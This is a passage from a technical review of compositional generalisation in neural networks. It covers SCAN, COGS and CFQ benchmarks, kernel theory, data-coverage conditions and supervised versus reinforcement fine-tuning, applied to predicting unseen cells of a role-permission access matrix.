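One of the two assumptions that matter most here is that the internal representation stays fixed while the model learns to read it out. This is approximately true of very wide networks and of networks with large initial weights. Lippl and Stachenfeld cite evidence that kernel models describe fine-tuning accurately under certain conditions. That seems plausible, since fine-tuning often makes small changes to a model that already works.

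The assumption of equal similarity is much less plausible for a pretrained model, which probably represents "accountant" and "treasurer" as closer to each other than either is to "developer". Lippl and Stachenfeld point out that such closeness would give a kernel model another, non-compositional basis for generalising. A fine-tuned transformer could then get the accountant's permission for bank statements right because the job titles are alike. Neutral role names remove this basis. Random differences in similarity don't replace it, because the predictions for new pairs are again additive when averaged over many random representations.

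Networks that change their representation during training can overcome this limit. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained small networks on some pairs of items to judge whether both items belong to the same hidden class, a task with the same structure as a department match. Networks with large initial weights behaved like kernel models and failed on new pairs, while networks with very small initial weights generalised correctly. In the successful networks, individual units had developed identical weights for items of the same class, so a unit that learned from the pairs A–B and B–C also responded correctly to A–C. The researchers attribute this to such networks' tendency to use few units, which favours sharing one unit between overlapping pairs over giving each pair its own.

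It is unclear which of these a transformer fine-tuned on access rules would resemble. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested image networks, including small Vision Transformers, and found that sums described the networks' answers well on tasks that a sum can solve. They did not test large language models, and they list variable-length text as future work. The theory is best read as a warning that perfect training accuracy on a department policy is no evidence of accuracy on unseen pairs.

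### Conditions on the training data

Other results start from the training data and ask what it must contain for new combinations to follow. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, consider outputs of the form

f(z) = C(φ₁(z₁), …, φ_K(z_K))

Each component function φ processes one part of the input, and the composition function C combines the results. In a department policy, φ₁ would give the department of a role, φ₂ would give the department of a permission, and C would check whether the two departments are the same.

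Training data has *compositional support* if every part that occurs in the test also occurs somewhere in training. For a permission matrix, this means at least one training cell for each role and each permission, which is already true by the definition of a held-out combination. The theorem also requires *sufficient support*, which means that the training examples containing a part must together be enough to determine everything that part contributes. In Wiedemer and colleagues' images of two overlapping shapes, a shape that is always partly hidden cannot be reconstructed. A role that appears in training only with denials, as can happen under random splitting, has a similar problem.

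Under these conditions, a model that uses the correct C and fits the training data exactly will get every new combination right. The proof also requires that the functions be differentiable and that the model's component functions be correct at one starting point. Job titles and yes-or-no decisions have no derivatives, so the guarantee does not cover a permission matrix as it stands. A more serious gap is that nobody gives a transformer C. Wiedemer and colleagues tested how much this matters by training a network with the composition built in and an ordinary network of about the same size. On familiar kinds of images, both reached an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. Over all combinations, the network with built-in composition stayed at 0.95, while the ordinary network fell to −0.50, which is worse than always predicting the average image.

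In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) group compositional support with two related conditions, connected support and sufficient data diversity. They trace connected support to Schug and colleagues (2024) and sufficient data diversity to Ahuja and Mansouri (2025). In their summary, the training data must include each part, or combination of parts, in every position and in sufficiently diverse combinations.

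If scores are additive, whether training determines a missing score depends on how the training cells connect. Roles and permissions can be drawn as points, with a line between a role and a permission wherever training supplies the score for that cell. If a chain of lines leads from r to p, alternately adding and subtracting the scores along it gives the missing score. The three-cell formula above is the shortest case. If the lines fall into two separate groups, adding 10 to every role score in one group and subtracting 10 from every permission score there changes the cells between the groups but none of the training cells. So a training set that pairs finance roles only with finance resources, and legal roles only with legal ones, does not determine whether a lawyer may read invoices, even if it includes every role and permission. Training text normally gives permits and denials instead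 of numerical scores, so even a connected set may leave some cells undetermined.

Diversity also helps, since a role seen with permissions from several departments is easier to characterise than one seen with permissions from only one. But these conditions give limited assurance here. Pruthi and colleagues measure how far training and test data differ in the parts that occur at each position and in the pairs of neighbouring parts. A new sequence of three operations can consist entirely of familiar neighbouring pairs, but a role-permission request contains only one pair, and in the test that pair is always absent from the training data.

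*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that a tester can check cell by cell. Two input fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they appear in at least k shared contexts in the training data and give the same result in every one. The *k-coverage* of a training set contains all inputs reachable from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments. In a permission matrix, two roles are equivalent if the training set has decisions for both on at least k of the same permissions and those decisions always agree. A held-out cell is covered if the training set has a decision for an equivalent role and the same permission, or for the same role and an equivalent permission. Longer chains of swaps also count.

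Coverage marks the outer limit for a learner that relies only on such swaps, which can't be expected to get anything beyond it right. For data-hungry tasks the limit is costly. Chang and colleagues prove a bound for two-step tasks, in which two inputs determine an intermediate result and this result combines with a third input to give the output. An example would be a person and a project that determine a role, which then determines the decision on a permission. With n possible values for each input and intermediate result, and training examples drawn at random, a learner needs about nᶜ examples to get every new combination of familiar steps right, where

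c = 2.5 − 0.5/k

and logarithmic factors are left out. For k = 2, doubling n multiplies the data needed by about 4.8.

The bound assumes n possible outputs. A permission decision has only two, so agreement is much weaker evidence that two roles are equivalent. If a quarter of all cells are permits, two unrelated roles agree on a given permission with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. They agree on four permissions about 15% of the time, and it takes ten to bring this below 1%. With 50 equally likely outputs, the number in Chang and colleagues' main experiment, two unrelated inputs agree on a single output only 2% of the time.

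Swapping also fails when one input affects the result by two routes, which Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity. If a project determines a person's role and also directly restricts access to certain files, two people with the same role in different projects are no longer interchangeable. However, a model that has learned a general property of a rule can go beyond coverage. For example, a model that has learned that the rule depends on equality can use a written statement of who works where, even if no comparable decision appears in training.

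### Composition in a single pass

Some access decisions need several steps, such as finding a user's role and then looking up what that role may do. Pruthi and colleagues, citing Peng and colleagues (2024), mention insufficient computational depth as an existing explanation for failures on multi-step tasks like this.

A counting argument shows the difficulty for a single attention layer. Suppose the prompt contains a table f that gives each of n users a role, a table g that gives each of n roles one of n access codes, and finally the name of a user x. The model must output g(f(x)). The last token receives information from both tables at once, so it cannot use f(x) to select an entry of g. All the information it receives about g must fit into the output of its attention heads. If each of H heads passes on d numbers and a normalising total, at t bits per number, that output contains at most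 H(d + 1)t bits.

There are nⁿ possible tables g, and telling them apart takes n log₂ n bits. If this exceeds H(d + 1)t, the last token must receive the same bits from two different tables. These tables differ in the code for at least one role, and if x has that role, the layer gives the same answer for both tables and is wrong for one of them. With 32 heads (H), 128 numbers per head (d) and 16 bits per number (t), the limit is 66,048 bits, and a table of about 5,350 roles exceeds it.

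A second layer removes this obstacle, because the first can fetch the role and the second can look up its code. Large language models have dozens of layers, but the number is fixed, while a chain of role inheritance can have any length. Writing out intermediate steps relaxes the limit because each written token becomes part of the input for the next pass. Once the model has written "Maria is a treasurer", the next pass needs only one lookup, and a longer chain takes more text.

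In a fine-tuned model the tables are in the weights instead of the prompt, so the bit count does not apply. The layers that use the role must still come after those that find it. A department match is easier, because a model can find the two departments in parallel and then compare them. If a transformer fails on such a held-out pair, lack of depth is probably not the reason.

Errors can build up across written steps. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that training on separate skills did not reliably carry over to tasks that combine them. They attribute this to accumulating errors and to intermediate states that the separate training never covered. If each of five steps independently has a 95% chance of being right, the whole chain has only about a 77% chance.

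### What a transformer can represent and what training finds

A transformer can easily represent a department match using four dimensions, one for each department. Let u(r) and v(p) be vectors with a 1 in the dimension of their department and zeros elsewhere. The product u(r) · v(p) is 1 if the departments match and 0 if they don't, so a threshold of ½ reproduces the policy. Attention computes products of this kind between tokens.

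We can infer little from this about held-out pairs, because a large enough network can also store the matrix as a list, with either answer for a held-out pair. The training procedure, starting weights and data determine which solution the network learns. Depth can even favour the list. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that in a random network with a common type of unit, the representation encodes only complete combinations as the number of layers grows without limit. A kernel model built on this representation memorises its training set and cannot generalise to new pairs.

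Their experiments also include a case where models can fail to learn a rule they are able to represent. Each input had a context and two features, and the context determined which feature decided the answer. An access policy would have this form if the resource's category normally determined access, but the role's category determined it in an emergency. A kernel model can represent the rule because the pairs of context and feature in every test input had appeared in training. In the hardest version, however, the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. Depending on depth and type of unit, kernel models got either all or none of the new combinations right. Convolutional networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers all scored worse than chance on them, but did better than chance when training left out fewer combinations and the context was a weaker cue.

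## Evidence from SCAN, COGS and related benchmarks

Most of the evidence on whether neural networks can recombine familiar parts comes from artificial translation tasks. A model translates short English commands or sentences into a formal notation for their meaning, and researchers keep certain combinations out of the training set. Although none of these tasks concerns permissions, some of their train-test splits have the same form as those of a permission matrix. Nine years of use have also shown how much a model's score can depend on training settings and on what it had learned in earlier training.

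### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The model must turn each command into a sequence of actions, of which there are six kinds:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

In SCAN, LTURN is a left turn, and "opposite left" means two left turns before the action. "Jump around right" means four right turns with a jump after each one. Fixed rules determine the correct output for every command, so a learner that has learned them can translate commands it has not seen.

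Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, an older design that reads a command one word at a time, in 180 configurations. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best configuration translated 99.8% of the rest correctly. Even after training on 4% of the commands, a network got about 93% right. But random splits leave few real gaps in the training data. Even a 2% sample contained every simple command in the test, either alone or as half of a longer command joined by "and" or "after".

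Systematic splits gave much lower scores. In the length split, the networks trained on commands that need at most 22 actions and were tested on commands that need 24 to 48. The best result was 20.8%. In the "jump" split, the training set contained "jump" only on its own but the other verbs in all their combinations, and the test set contained commands such as "jump twice". The best result was 1.2%.

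Accuracy on the same test was 90.3% when "turn left" replaced "jump". Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the networks having seen LTURN within longer output sequences, since it also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", while JUMP occurred only in the answer to "jump". With 8 different "jump" combinations in training, accuracy on the others was 38.3%, and with 32 it was 88.4%. A system that had learned that "x twice" means "do x, then do x again" could have carried out "jump twice" without any of these combinations in training.

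The "jump" split arguably tests how fast a network learns a nearly new word. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) therefore introduces splits in which every word is thoroughly familiar and only the combination is new. It uses the best recurrent network from the earlier study.

| Missing from training | Still in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "jump around right" | "jump around left", "walk around right" | 98.43% |
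| any verb + "opposite right" | "jump opposite left", "walk right" | 47.62% |
| any verb + "right" | "jump left", "walk around right" | 23.49% |
| any verb + "around right" | "jump around left", "walk right" | 2.46% |

After training on "around right" with just one other verb, the network could apply the phrase to "jump" with almost perfect accuracy. It could not infer "around right" from "around left" and "right" when no training command combined the two words. As commands containing the phrase were added, accuracy rose gradually, reaching about 70% with 64 commands and peaking only at 512. Loula and colleagues conclude that the network was accumulating evidence for specific cases rather than forming a general rule. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response to Lake and Baroni, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation, so high scores on it also need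 careful interpretation.

### COGS

Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen designed *COGS* to cover more of English grammar than SCAN does. The model translates a sentence into a logical form:

A hedgehog ate the cake → ∗cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

The subscript on each x gives the position of a word in the sentence, counting from 0, so x₂ stands for the eating event. The agent is the eater, the theme is the food, and the asterisk marks "the". The training set has 24,155 examples, and the generalisation test has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 types of generalisation.

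| Group | Types | In training | At test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known word in a new grammatical role | 9 | A hedgehog ate the cake | The baby liked the hedgehog |
| Known verb in a new construction | 6 | The crocodile blessed William | A muffin was blessed |
| Known noun with a new class of verb | 3 | A cobra helped a dog | The cobra froze |
| Noun with a modifier, in a new role | 1 | Noah ate the cake on the plate | The cake on the table burned |
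| Deeper nesting | 2 | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor |

The 18 types in the first three groups need lexical generalisation, because a word appears in a familiar sentence structure for the first time. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this as learning to fill fixed templates. The other three types need structural generalisation, because the structure is new.

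The original experiments used small networks without pretraining. Every type of network got at least 96% of the ordinary test sentences right, but the transformers averaged only 35% on the generalisation test. Accuracy was zero or close to it on structural types and varied widely with the random seed on lexical types, although every transformer run generalised from active to passive almost perfectly. Making the transformer five times larger didn't help. Giving it 100 examples of each critical word instead of one helped, but only on lexical types.

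A model that gets every lexical item right and every structural item wrong scores 18/21, or 85.7%. Most of the improved scores described below lie between 81% and 85%, but an average doesn't show which items a model got right. However, *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites work from the same year in which models similar in size to its own got nearly 90% of the lexical items right and almost none of the structural ones.

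The notation may explain part of the structural failure. With a simplified logical form, the same two figures were above 95% and about 10%. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of the logical form that strongly affect the scores.

### Maximum compound divergence

Each SCAN split rests on someone's idea of what ought to be hard. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, wanted a measurement instead. They call the basic elements of an example atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. If training contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a good test question is "Who produced Inception?", which has the same atoms in a new compound. To compare training and test, they compute a divergence

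D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of item k in the training and test sets. D is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they have no item in common. For atoms α is 0.5. For compounds it is 0.1, which gives more weight to whether a compound occurs in training at all than to how often. A program then distributes the examples so that compound divergence is as high as possible while atom divergence stays at or below 0.02. The result is a maximum compound divergence (MCD) split.

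Keysers and colleagues also built CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions that a model must translate into database queries. A transformer without pretraining got 98.5% right on a random split of CFQ and 17.9% on the MCD splits. On SCAN the figures were 100% and 1.1%. Compound divergence predicted accuracy on CFQ far better than the difference in length between training and test examples did. MCD splits seem harder than most hand-made ones. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports that GECA, which creates extra training examples by recombining existing ones, reached 82% on the "jump" and "around right" splits but less than 52% on MCD splits.

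The 64-cell permission matrix from earlier fits this scheme, with roles and permissions as atoms and role-permission pairs as compounds. Each role and each permission accounts for an eighth of the training cells and an eighth of the test cells, so atom divergence is 0. Compound divergence is 1 because no pair occurs in both sets. However, it is 1 for every test of held-out pairs, including tests that a model can solve by copying a similar role, so it cannot be used to rank these tests by difficulty. Withholding the whole finance block gives an atom divergence of about 0.55, far above the limit, because the test set then contains only finance roles and resources. A model could fail that test because of the changed mix of roles and resources as well as the new pairs.

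### What training settings changed

Some early failures had mundane causes. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, trained transformers on the same tasks, again without pretraining, and raised accuracy on COGS from 35% to 81%. The largest cause was early stopping, the practice of ending training once accuracy or loss on ordinary validation data no longer improves. On COGS, accuracy on ordinary data reaches 100% while accuracy on new combinations is still rising. Removing early stopping from the original code alone raised accuracy to 65%. The original setup was also sensitive to the random seed, and changing the seed from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy to 2.5%.

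Representing a token's position by its distance from other tokens, instead of its place in the sequence, was the decisive change on the length split of SCAN. A transformer with this change and the same weights in every layer got 100% of the longer commands right when trained on up to 26 actions, but only 20% with the original limit of 22. About 80% of the test commands at that limit contain combinations that never appear in training, so the remaining difficulty comes more from the combinations than from the length. Accuracy on the MCD splits of CFQ rose only from 19% to 20%.

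Keysers and colleagues recommend choosing a model's settings for these tasks on a random split, because choosing them on new combinations would leak information about the test. Csordás and colleagues reply that validation scores on such a split are all close to 100%, so they do not help in choosing between settings. A permission study can avoid both problems by choosing its settings on held-out cells of one artificial matrix and running the final test on another with different roles and permission assignments.

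*Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports that many approaches now score almost perfectly on SCAN and COGS but rely on extra artificial training data or on drastic changes to the network that nobody has shown to work at scale outside these benchmarks. An organisation that fine-tunes a standard language model would lack the modified network and, in most cases, the extra data.

### Pretraining and familiar words

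Pretraining changed the "jump" result more than anything else. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) fine-tuned T5, a transformer that Google had pretrained mainly on English web pages, and compared it with randomly initialised networks of the same design. The two versions of T5 had about 220 million and about 3 billion weights.

| Model | "Jump" | "Jump around right" | "Around right" | Length | COGS |
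|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, from scratch | 0.0% | 100.0% | 18.1% | 7.5% | 32.3% |
| Smaller, pretrained | 93.6% | 93.6% | 38.4% | 13.5% | 83.3% |
| Larger, from scratch | 0.0% | 11.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 15.5% |
| Larger, pretrained | 96.1% | 100.0% | 37.0% | 8.3% | 84.1% |

The benefit is uneven. Pretraining nearly solved the "jump" split, helped much less with "around right" and did little for length.

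The "jump" and COGS scores are open to objection because pretrained models may have already seen the word uses that these tests withhold from training. For example, COGS tests "hedgehog" as an object on the assumption that the model has seen it only as a subject, but web pages contain many sentences in which someone sees or feeds a hedgehog. Kim and colleagues raised this problem of uncontrolled lexical exposure in 2022 and argued that it inflates the scores of pretrained models. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* supports their argument with a word-replacement experiment and adds that the inflation also distorts comparisons between pretrained models and models trained from scratch.

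Orhan's other experiments suggest that exposure to the words explains only part of the benefit of pretraining. He fine-tuned a model that had learned only to translate German into French. It scored 62.7% on "jump" and 83.4% on COGS, compared with 2.9% and 62.7% for the same architecture trained from scratch, although both tasks are in English. A T5-sized model pretrained on protein sequences scored 0.0% and 16.1%. So pretraining on language appears to teach something general about sequences that helps with new combinations, and knowing the particular words helps further.

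In a permission test, the neutral role names suggested earlier would remove most of the advantage from familiar words but not this general benefit.

### Larger models and better prompts

*Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Qiu, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) tested whether larger models close the remaining gap. It compared models of different sizes under three methods: full fine-tuning, which updates every weight; prompt tuning, which trains only a few vectors placed before the input; and in-context learning, which puts examples in the prompt and trains nothing.

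With full fine-tuning, accuracy on new combinations generally stayed flat or fell as models grew. Where it stayed flat, this was probably not because scores were already near the maximum. Larger models wrote better-formed outputs but could also overfit. Prompt tuning improved more with size and sometimes beat fine-tuning. In-context learning also improved, but it usually scored below smaller fine-tuned models and depended heavily on which examples the prompt contained. Orhan's COGS scores also changed little with size, as a model about 14 times larger gained less than one percentage point, but his average over the SCAN splits rose from 65.2% to 76.3%.

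LoRA, the method used in the access-control studies described earlier, changes the model more than prompt tuning but less than full fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues suggest that methods that train few weights could make better use of scale, but they tested only prompt tuning, so we can only guess whether LoRA behaves the same way.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou et al., 2022) describes a prompting method in which a model from the GPT-3 family breaks each SCAN command into shorter ones and translates these in order, with the earlier answers added to the prompt. With 14 worked examples and no additional training, the model got at least 99% right on every split, including length. With chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, it got 16% on the length split.

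The model therefore had the ability to translate long commands but needed a procedure to reduce each one to familiar steps. This is encouraging for policies with several steps, such as inheritance through a chain of roles. It is less encouraging for a single missing cell, which has no shorter version to start from, unless the model can first recall the rule and the relevant departments.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

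*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) tests whether the training signal partly causes poor compositional generalisation. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for predicting each next token of the correct answer but never scores the whole answer, which can be wrong even if most of its tokens are right. Reinforcement learning lets the model write complete answers and scores those.

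Fu and Liu fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on SCAN, COGS, CFQ and GeoQuery, a set of questions about American geography that a model translates into queries. For reinforcement learning they used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes eight answers to the same input, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. GRPO then computes

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

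where μ is the average reward of the eight answers and σ their standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive A more probable and the others less so. Suppose two of the eight answers are correct and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Then μ is 0.25 and σ about 0.43, so each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that input. This helps explain why training from the start with reinforcement learning was unstable, and why Fu and Liu began with a round of supervised fine-tuning. Their results therefore show the effect of adding reinforcement learning to supervised training, not of replacing it.

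They tried two rewards. The binary reward is the one in the example. The composite reward gives partial credit:

R = 0.1 × R_prim + 0.2 × R_comp

R_prim is the share of the correct answer's basic elements that appear in the model's answer, in any order. R_comp compares only the patterns of the two answers. For SCAN, it replaces the actions with variables, so that JUMP JUMP LTURN becomes x₁ x₁ x₂, and counts the positions that match.

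The table gives the percentage of exactly correct outputs, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, binary | Llama, composite | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, binary | Qwen, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 21.8 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
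| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 52.1 | 73.7 | 75.3 | 77.9 |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.2 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 33.8 |
| CFQ, average of three MCD splits | 81.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

Reinforcement learning did better in every row, but outside the length splits it usually gained one to three points. With only three runs, the smallest differences could be chance. The two rewards performed about equally well, so a right-or-wrong signal seems to be enough, which would suit permissions because every decision is either right or wrong.

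In the supervised columns, CFQ scores have changed the most, rising from about 20% for transformers without pretraining to around 80%. COGS scores have not changed since Csordás and colleagues reached 81% with a far smaller network, and both models still score below the 85.7% that lexical items alone could give. On "turn left", Llama scores 69%, compared with 90% for the recurrent networks in 2017. The setups differ too much for a strict comparison, but eight billion pretrained weights do not guarantee success on a simple new combination. All these datasets were public long before the two models appeared, so their pretraining data may have included some of the material.

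Fu and Liu examined supervised models' errors on CFQ and GeoQuery by taking every three-token sequence in an incorrect answer that was not in the correct one and counting how often it occurred in the training outputs. These sequences were more common in the training outputs for supervised models than for the other models. Fu and Liu conclude that supervised models overfit common combinations and fall back on them when they encounter a new one. The evidence is suggestive, though each model made its errors on a somewhat different set of questions. In the 64-cell matrix, 36 of the 48 training decisions are denials, so a similar habit would produce false denials on exactly the four held-out permits.

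Fu and Liu also let the models answer several times. On the length split of SCAN, supervised Llama's first answer was right in 11.0% of cases, and at least one of its ten answers was right in 23.8%. After reinforcement learning with the composite reward, these figures were 23.9% and 24.4%. Reinforcement learning mainly made the model more likely to choose correct answers it could already produce, and added few new ones. This distinction nearly disappears for permissions, because a model that is at all unsure will give both possible answers within ten tries. Reinforcement learning is still relevant to permissions because it changed which answer the model prefers.

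### From commands to permissions

The splits correspond to different permission tests.

| Benchmark case | Permission case |
|---|---|
| "Jump" occurs only on its own | A role occurs only in its written definition |
| "Jump around right" is missing | One role-permission pair is missing |
| "Around right" is missing with every verb | No role has a decision on editing payroll, though training covers editing and payroll separately |
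| "Hedgehog" moves from subject to object | A treasurer who only ever asked for access is now the person whose file someone else wants to read |
| Longer commands or deeper nesting | A longer chain of inheritance than any in training |

The closest match to a held-out role-permission combination is SCAN's "jump around right", where even a recurrent network got 98%. That is encouraging, but "jump" behaves exactly like "walk" and "run" in SCAN, so a network can succeed by treating the verbs as interchangeable. The accountant and the treasurer in the 64-cell matrix are interchangeable in the same way. The result gives little evidence of how a network would handle an accountant who lacks the treasurer's clearance, because SCAN has no verb that behaves like the others in most combinations but differs in one.

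It is harder to predict how a model will handle a role it has encountered only in a definition. Pretrained models did well on "jump", but that word was already in their pretraining data, whereas "Role 4" would be new to them. The model would also have to combine the definition with decisions about another role, which may come from a separate document.

SCAN and COGS also differ in scoring, because they count an output as correct only if every symbol is right. A longer output is more likely to contain an error, as is a longer series of written reasoning steps. On the length split, Llama with the composite reward matched the correct pattern at 92% of positions but got only 23% of the sequences exactly right. A model can therefore score low on these benchmarks even when much of its composition is correct.

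Permission decisions have the opposite problem, because a model choosing between two answers can be right by guessing, and different combinations often lead to the same output (composition equivalence). *Improving Compositional Generalization in Classification Tasks via Structure Annotations* (2021) describes a related difficulty in turning CFQ into a binary classification task. The wrong queries had to come from the predictions of trained models, because the task would otherwise have been too easy and would probably not have required composition. The equivalent for permissions is to include requests that look plausible but should be denied, such as one from the right department but with too low a clearance. Requests from roles that do not exist, which made up a quarter of the examples in the study by Almheiri and colleagues, are much easier to refuse.

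COGS also leaves out exceptions. English speakers say "Jane shipped John the cake" as well as "Jane shipped the cake to John", but they don't say "Emma donated the museum the book". Kim and Linzen included only verbs that follow the general pattern, and left the question of when a model should not generalise to later work. A model that extends every pattern without exception can therefore do very well on COGS, but it would grant false permits under an access policy with exceptions.

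## Controlled experiments on coverage and function composition

When a model fails a SCAN or COGS split, the failure is hard to interpret because the new combinations often differ from the training data in several ways at once. Some researchers have therefore built tasks small enough to list every combination and choose exactly which ones a model is trained on. Their results look contradictory because the same network can get every new combination wrong with one set of functions and nearly every one right with another, but much of the difference seems to come from the training data. The effect of training data matters for permissions because a permission matrix contains only two different answers.

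### Six functions in sequence

Pruthi and colleagues gave small transformers a list of functions and a string of six letters. The models had to apply the functions in order and write the resulting string. For example, "sort, then shift" puts the letters in alphabetical order and then replaces each one with the next letter, which turns "hjfsdb" into "cegikt". Every function in the test also occurs in training, so only the sequence is new. If no function occurs twice, six functions make 30 sequences of length two and 720 of length six. The models trained on a random 80% of the sequences of a given length.

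A direct model learned to write only the final string. A step-by-step model learned to write the string after each function as well.

Pruthi and colleagues used two sets of functions. One contained string operations, such as sorting, shifting, keeping only the vowels and finding the most frequent letter. The other contained six random substitution tables, each replacing every letter with a different one. In some runs they also added an identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

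| Functions | Identity function added | Direct model on new sequences | Step-by-step model on new sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution tables | no | 0% at every length | near perfect |
| Substitution tables | yes | near perfect | near perfect |
| String operations | no | well above zero, best at lengths 4 to 6 | near perfect |
| String operations | yes | near perfect | near perfect |

All the models reached 100% on their training data and 90–100% on new strings with familiar sequences, so the zero in the first row does not reflect a failure to learn the tables. If training had included table 3 followed by table 5, a direct model could apply that sequence to strings it had never seen, but it could not apply table 5 followed by table 3 if training had left that order out. A larger network, with 12 layers instead of three, showed similar trends.

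### Composition equivalence

The identity function helps a direct model because it makes many sequences equivalent. It can go in any of seven positions among the six substitution tables without changing the result, so the 5,040 orderings of the seven functions produce only 720 different mappings from input to output. After a random split, almost every test sequence has an equivalent sequence in training, and the model can reuse what it learned for that sequence.

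Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence. Two sequences F and F′ are equivalent on a set of inputs S if

F(x) = F′(x) for every x in S

They measure how much of a test it affects by a share:

δ = test sequences with an equivalent in training ÷ all test sequences

String operations have such equivalences even without an identity function. "Sort, then shift" and "shift, then sort" both turn "hjfsdb" into "cegikt", and they give the same output for every string that doesn't contain a z (which shifts to an a). To find partial equivalences like this one, Pruthi and colleagues ran the sequences on 1,000 random strings and linked any two whose outputs matched in at least about 1% of cases. Sequences connected by a chain of links formed a class. The researchers then varied how many classes the training and test sets shared.

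| Test sequences that share a class with training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the direct model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

Accuracy stays well below the share of test sequences that have an equivalent in training. At 50% sharing, a model that got every such sequence right would score at least 50%, but the direct model scored 10%. One equivalent in training is often too few. In a similar experiment with substitution tables, direct models needed four or five members of a class in training before they could handle the others.

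The results depend on how similar two sequences must be to count as equivalent. When Pruthi and colleagues linked only sequences that agreed on at least 95% of strings, accuracy with no shared classes was 84%. It was 28% with a threshold of 50%, and 4% with a threshold of 1% in this version of the experiment. They attribute the high scores to partial equivalences that the stricter thresholds missed, which seems right for sequences that agree on, say, 90% of strings.

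But the 1% threshold makes the test very severe. It sorts the 720 sequences into only 14 classes, and sequences in the same class tend to end with the same functions. Keeping a whole class out of training therefore also keeps out some endings, so the test differs from training in where functions occur as well as in the overall function. The experiment with substitution tables and no identity function is cleaner evidence. Its random split spread the functions fairly evenly over training and test, and accuracy was still zero.

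Pruthi and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models. Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned on the string operations, showed the same pattern, with high accuracy when training and test shared classes and low accuracy when they did not. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with LoRA to predict the output of short programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. They chose nine problems with six solutions each and added four solutions per problem to the fine-tuning data for none, five or all nine problems, keeping the total amount of data constant. Accuracy on a problem rose substantially when the data included other solutions to it and only minimally when it did not. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this.

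The Llama experiment is the closest of these to how an organisation would fine-tune a model, but it is a weak test of recombination because a programming problem with no solution in the training data may need steps that the data never covered. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control the composition of real programs, and they do not claim that equivalence is the only cause of the gains. They also leave open whether their findings extend beyond sequences to hierarchical structures, which would include a role hierarchy.

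### A second look at an older result

*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) compared direct and step-by-step training on substitution tables. Each sequence had five positions, each filled by one of four tables or the identity function, giving 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences. A transformer trained with the step-by-step format on about 100 of them handled all 3,125 almost perfectly. Training on single functions without any combinations was not enough. An older type of recurrent network failed even with the step-by-step format.

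The direct transformer failed to generalise after training on 2,000 of the 3,125 sequences. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the order of the layers. A direct model has to apply all five functions in one pass. If it applies F in one layer and G in a later one, it can compute "F, then G", but for "G, then F" it needs another copy of F after G. Training may have to include most orders before the network has copies of every function where it needs them.

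The older paper's direct model still scored well above zero, and Pruthi and colleagues interpret this result differently. They note that the older paper appears to average accuracy over training and test sequences. A model that got the 2,000 training sequences right and the other 1,125 wrong would then score 64% with no generalisation at all. The identity function in the older design also made some sequences equivalent. If so, the direct model probably did even worse on truly new sequences than the older graphs suggest. The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns why new sequences are hard for a direct model and the other why its score was not zero.

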